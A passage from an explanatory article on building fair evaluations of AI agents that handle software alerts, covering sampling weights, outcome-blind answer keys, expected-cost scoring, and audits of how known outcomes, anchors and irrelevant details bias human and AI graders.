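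Organisations can make future cases easier to build by recording what people know and debate at the time of a decision. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), a thesis that reviews remedies for the bias, discusses keeping such records. In two experiments, people remembered their own forecasts with less bias when they were given the notes they had made while forecasting. The notes may have reminded them of their answers, so it is less certain that notes help people judge somebody else's decision.

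### Quiet cases and their weights

An audit of births in Norway shows how a test can include cases that ended well. In *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues (2019) studied breech babies, who are positioned bottom or feet first. For each birth in which the baby died, they looked for two in which the baby survived, at the same hospital, close in time and with the same type of delivery. After exclusions, they had 19 hospital births that ended in death and 29 that did not. Reviewers judged the care suboptimal in seven of the deaths (37%) and two of the survivals (7%). Including the survivals made it possible to check whether suboptimal care was more common when a baby died.

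Matching cases in this way changes how common each ending is, because most breech babies survive. Sampling weights can correct for this. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar alerts, 50 were outages and 950 were quiet. Suppose the designer can prepare only 95 of the quiet ones and picks them at random. Each had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so each should count ten times. In general,

estimated total cost = Σ cᵢ / πᵢ

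where cᵢ is the cost of the agent's choice in case i and πᵢ is the chance that case i had of entering the test.

| Policy | Minutes lost without weights | Minutes lost with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Always roll back | 200 + 380 = 580 | 200 + 3,800 = 4,000 |
| Always wait | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Without weights, rolling back looks much better. With them, the test gives the true totals from 145 cases instead of 1,000.

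The smaller test is less precise for policies that treat some quiet alerts differently. The best policy in the example was to roll back only when an extra warning sign appeared, which loses 940 minutes. The sample would include about seven of the 68 quiet alerts with that sign, and each would add 40 minutes to the total. The estimate would typically be off by about 95 minutes. That is accurate enough to show that this policy beats always waiting, but not to separate two policies that are nearly equally good.

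The designer also has to know how many quiet alerts there were, and many organisations don't keep count. A rough figure may be enough, because waiting beats rolling back whenever there were more than 325 quiet alerts, so any weight above about 3.4 gives the same result.

Quiet cases also tend to leave shorter records, since few people write a report about an alert that led to no outage. If the outage files run to ten pages and the quiet ones to half a page, a model can tell them apart by length. Building both kinds of file from the same raw logs avoids this.

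### Writing the key without the ending

Hindsight can't affect an answer key that experts write before the case has ended. A team could save every alert as it arrives and immediately ask experts what they would do. This would also capture the alerts that don't lead to outages. But collecting enough cases can be slow. If 5% of alerts become outages, the team needs about 1,000 alerts to get 50 outages. Chi and colleagues note a similar problem with live forecasting tests, which can take weeks or months to produce answers and are hard to repeat.

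For older incidents, the designer can use experts who don't know the outcome. Bjellmo and colleagues had two obstetricians from other hospitals review each birth without learning whether the baby had lived. They had to say for every birth whether a planned caesarean would have prevented a death if there had been one, so the question didn't reveal which babies had died. They also predicted whether each baby had survived. A designer could use such predictions to check for leakage, since experts who guess outcomes far better than the evidence allows have probably seen a clue.

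Hindsight could still have biased the audit in two ways. The lead researcher, who had read the full hospital records, wrote the summaries for the blind reviewers and could have picked out facts that pointed to the outcome. The final verdicts also came from a meeting that included two reviewers who knew the outcomes. An answer key should use the judgments that blind experts record before any such meeting.

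Experts often disagree, and an answer key that allows only one response hides this. Suppose ten experts who don't know the outcome consider an alert. Six would roll back, three would first spend two minutes checking the logs, and one would wait. The designer could give full marks for either of the first two answers. Accepting both makes the test more lenient and so less able to tell good models apart, and it doesn't help when all the experts share the same bad habit. Asking the experts to estimate the risks and drawbacks of each option would show whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters.

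For long tasks, separate criteria can give credit for good steps that led to a poor result. In *DeepFinance* (2026), a benchmark of investment analysis, finance professionals write separate criteria for whether the output is correct, whether the agent found and used the relevant evidence, and whether that evidence supports its assumptions and decisions. However, graders see the finished work alongside the steps, so a bad result might still lower the marks for judgment. Grading the judgment first, with the finished work hidden, would reduce that risk.

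Existing professional rules can also supply the answer key. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical scoring systems to test whether a model recognises when it has enough information to make a judgment. The patient's later outcome can't change the correct answer.

### Scoring the expected cost

If the designer can estimate the risks and costs, the test can score a choice by its average cost over everything that might have happened:

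expected cost = Σ P(s | file) × C(choice, s)

where s is a possible state of affairs, such as "this alert is an outage", P is its probability given the file, and C is the cost of the choice in that state. The agent's penalty is the expected cost of its choice minus that of the best available choice.

In the alert example, 32 of the 100 alerts with the warning sign were outages. Waiting on such an alert loses 9.6 minutes on average (32% of 30) and rolling back loses 4, so the penalty for waiting is 5.6 minutes. Of the other 900 alerts, 18 were outages. Waiting on one of these 900 alerts loses 0.6 minutes on average, so the penalty for rolling back is 3.4 minutes. The agent gets the same penalty whether or not the alert became an outage.

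These probabilities are based on how often similar alerts became outages. Gordon suggests giving such frequencies to human graders too, because people who focus on one case tend to forget how similar cases turned out. But graders who know the outcome may choose the wrong comparison cases, so the designer should define the comparison group before looking at the outcomes.

Often the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. If the chance of an outage is between 10% and 20%, it could be above or below the 13% at which rolling back becomes worthwhile, so the answer key should accept either choice.

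### Do the agent's choices fit together?

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a measure that needs no answer key. Helzner argues that outcome keys measure the wrong thing, because the outcome of a choice usually depends partly on events the decision-maker can't control. Outcome keys also leave out what the decision-maker believed and wanted. Outcomes are a defensible measure only under strong assumptions, for example, that the decision-maker had suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

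Keys made by experts avoid the dependence on luck, but Helzner points out that they are expensive and depend on which experts the designer asks. The alternative is to check whether the agent's choices are consistent with some set of probabilities and values. Under subjective expected utility theory, a decision-maker assigns a probability to each state of the world and a value to each result, then picks the option with the highest average value. Helzner measures how closely an agent follows this rule with

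P(choose r) = exp(α × uᵣ) / Σ exp(α × uₛ)

where uᵣ is the expected utility of option r, the sum covers all the options, and α is the agent's sensitivity to the differences between them. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random. If two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, an agent with α = 10 picks the better one 73% of the time, and one with α = 50 does so 99% of the time.

A designer could apply the idea by showing an agent the same alert with different stated risks of an outage. An agent that rolls back at 5% but waits at 20% has made inconsistent choices, regardless of how either alert turned out. But an agent that rolls back even at 1% could be consistent if it counts an outage as a loss of at least 400 minutes. The check therefore won't detect an agent that is consistently too cautious, though it can catch erratic ones.

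Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and gambles with urns. He varied each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and detected an effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. This shows that the method can be applied to real choices, but it is little evidence of how well models handle incidents. Realistic amounts of data also revealed little about the beliefs and values behind the choices.

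### Auditing a grader with swapped endings

The test designer can hide the outcome from the grader by deleting everything after the decision point, along with final scores, labels such as "incident" and file names that reveal the outcome. Hiding it may matter more for long records. Gordon cites a 1981 experiment by Pennington in which a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias than a short one.

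An audit with outcome-swapped pairs shows how much harm a leaked ending would do. The designer takes a set of decisions, writes a good and a bad ending for each, and has the grader score every copy in a fresh session. The effect of the ending is

shift = mean score with the good ending − mean score with the bad ending

It helps to add a third copy without an ending. Here is an invented example with scores from 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass:

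| Decision | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| B (sound) | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| C (unsound) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| D (unsound) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The shift is 2 points. Knowing the bad ending makes the grader fail a sound decision (B), and knowing the good ending makes it pass an unsound one (D). The middle column also shows that the grader can tell sound decisions from unsound ones when it doesn't know the ending. This needs checking separately, because a grader that gave every decision a 7 would have a shift of zero but be useless.

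The same calculation gives a shift of about 1 point for the supervisors in Rotterdam. Van Sassen and colleagues gave each supervisor only one version of each case and didn't tell them the purpose of the study beforehand. An AI grader can score both versions of a case, because a fresh session has no memory of the other version. The audit still needs many cases. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 pairs measure the shift to within about 0.4 points, but four pairs are too few for a useful estimate.

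The endings must differ only in things the agent couldn't have known. If the bad ending mentions that a backup was empty, the grader learns that the agent failed to check it, and a lower score may be fair. It would be better for the endings to depend on chance, such as whether traffic surged that night.

Designers can't rely on existing bias tests to catch hindsight bias in AI graders. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 biases, such as favouring longer answers, but did not test whether knowing the outcome affected their grades. It found that even strong graders were prone to several of the 12.

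### Can a grader learn to ignore the ending?

If the grader has to see the outcome, the designer might tell it to disregard the outcome, though this rarely works on people. Gordon reports that hindsight bias did not shrink when researchers paid people for accuracy, urged them to try harder or warned them about the bias. Neither group discussion nor feedback followed by another attempt helped.

Motavalli and Nestel recommend imagining other endings, but this helps only if people actually list them. Even listing them failed in an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (1997), in which professional judges assessed an auditor who had misjudged a company's prospects. The outcome bias disappeared when the researchers instead asked judges to list everyone who would have suffered if the auditor had made the opposite assessment and been wrong. Gordon notes that the researchers did not ask for probability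 estimates. The judges may have seen the original risks more clearly, or they may have just found a reason to excuse the auditor.

Studies of AI graders in 2026 had mixed results, and most tested biases other than hindsight bias. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answers when it was given the person's race and gender with its answers when it wasn't.

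Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed graders a low score that was picked at random but presented as coming from an earlier review. Seven of eight graders gave lower marks after seeing it. The researchers then tested two remedies on GPT-4.1 using a single summary, and also on 219 marketing messages that the grader had to classify after seeing a wrong label from an earlier review.

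The table shows how far the unwanted information moved GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Lower numbers are better.

| Unwanted information | No remedy | Told to ignore it | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender (Christian and Mazor): distance from the blind answer, in log-odds | 3.85 | 4.64 | not tested |
| Low earlier score (Kapetanovic and colleagues): points lost out of 5 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
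| Wrong earlier label (Kapetanovic and colleagues): accuracy lost, in percentage points | 7.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

The instruction to ignore the information worked only for the wrong labels. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, it reduced some of the average bias between groups but moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender was much worse, with a distance of 9.24 from the blind answers.

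Step-by-step reasoning increased the effect of the low score. Its benefit against the wrong labels was too small to distinguish from chance, and it made the grader less accurate even when there was no label. The instructions that Nakayashiki added for agents writing lessons helped only some models, so a designer should test any such wording on the grader that will use it.

Asking a model for several estimates instead of one is not a dependable remedy for hindsight bias. Jhang tested this by asking for five weighted estimates. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting, this raised the hindsight shift by about 4.5 points from its negative starting value. In another part of the experiment, the models learned the outcome and then had to say how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Giving five estimates made gpt-oss-120b's error 10.7 points larger and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 4.2 points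 smaller.

Removing the information worked in Christian and Mazor's study. They gave a fresh copy of the model a version of the case without race or gender, then showed its answer to the original model. The original model usually followed that answer but sometimes overrode it. Letting models remove the details themselves was less reliable. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the requests it sent to its copy. A test designer can remove the outcome from the case and use only the grade from a copy that hasn't been shown it.

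### What would a careful professional have done?

Many incidents lack reliable probabilities and costs. In negligence law, the standard for such cases is whether someone acted as a reasonably careful person would have in the same circumstances. As in the substitution test, the grader of an AI agent that handles software alerts could ask what a competent engineer might reasonably have done with the same file, tools and time. More than one choice can meet this standard.

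The standard can match the expected-cost approach. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner had a duty to take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. With a burden of 4 minutes and a loss of 30, this gives the same 13% threshold for rolling back.

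However, asking about reasonable care does not prevent hindsight bias. Knowledge of the harm swayed the German judges even though they were applying a negligence standard. Gordon describes how courts partly avoid this by asking whether the person followed professional customs and regulations that existed before the harm. This works best when the rules are clear, but in medicine, up-to-date guidelines cover only a small minority of conditions and rarely fit a patient exactly.

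The Norwegian audit shows another limit of such rules. All 48 hospital births followed the national guidelines in force at the time, yet the reviewers considered the care suboptimal in nine of them. An answer key based only on the guidelines would have passed all 48. The reviewers' extra criticisms may well have been right, but Bjellmo and colleagues call that part of the assessment highly subjective.

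Human graders might be less swayed by known outcomes if their work also included cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Judges who knew what a police search had found overestimated how likely the search was to succeed, but their rulings on whether it was legal hardly changed. Gordon suggests that this may be because judges also approve search warrants in advance, so they have developed rules of thumb without knowing the results. Gordon's explanation is speculative, and so is its extension to graders.

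The designer still has to decide whether to compare the agent with a person or with another AI system. A person might reasonably skip 10,000 lines of logs during an emergency, while an AI agent could search them in seconds. It seems sensible to require at least the care expected of a human professional, plus any checks the agent could easily have made.

### Cases that these methods can't fix

Some cases are too famous to hide by removing names. Without names, the file on Flight 1549 still describes a bird strike, two failed engines and a river beside a large city. Disguise can work on people. Gordon describes an exercise in which trainee Israeli intelligence officers receive lightly disguised reports from before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Year after year, they fail to predict the attack, although the lessons of that war are well known in Israel. Gordon heard this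 from colleagues who served in the intelligence corps, and it is not a published experiment. A language model may recognise the pattern more easily, and heavier disguise could change the facts that the right answer depends on, so it may be better to leave very famous cases out of the test.

An unusual incident may have no comparable cases from which to estimate a probability. Experts can still give a range, but sometimes every choice is defensible at some probability in that range. Such a case can't separate good decisions from bad ones, so the designer should leave it unscored.

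Hiding the outcome from graders can also hide a real mistake. Suppose an agent makes a backup, sees the message "completed" and deletes the original data. The backup later turns out to be empty, which a quick look at its size would have revealed. A grader who sees only the log up to the deletion could easily miss that the agent should have checked the backup first.

The test designer can have the grader record a grade before learning the outcome, then reveal the outcome. The grader may then change the grade only by citing a fact that the agent had, or could easily have found, before it decided. This second check should cover good outcomes as well as bad ones, or it will miss careless decisions that happened to turn out well. Knowing the outcome may still make a missed fact look more obvious than it was, so the designer should publish both grades.
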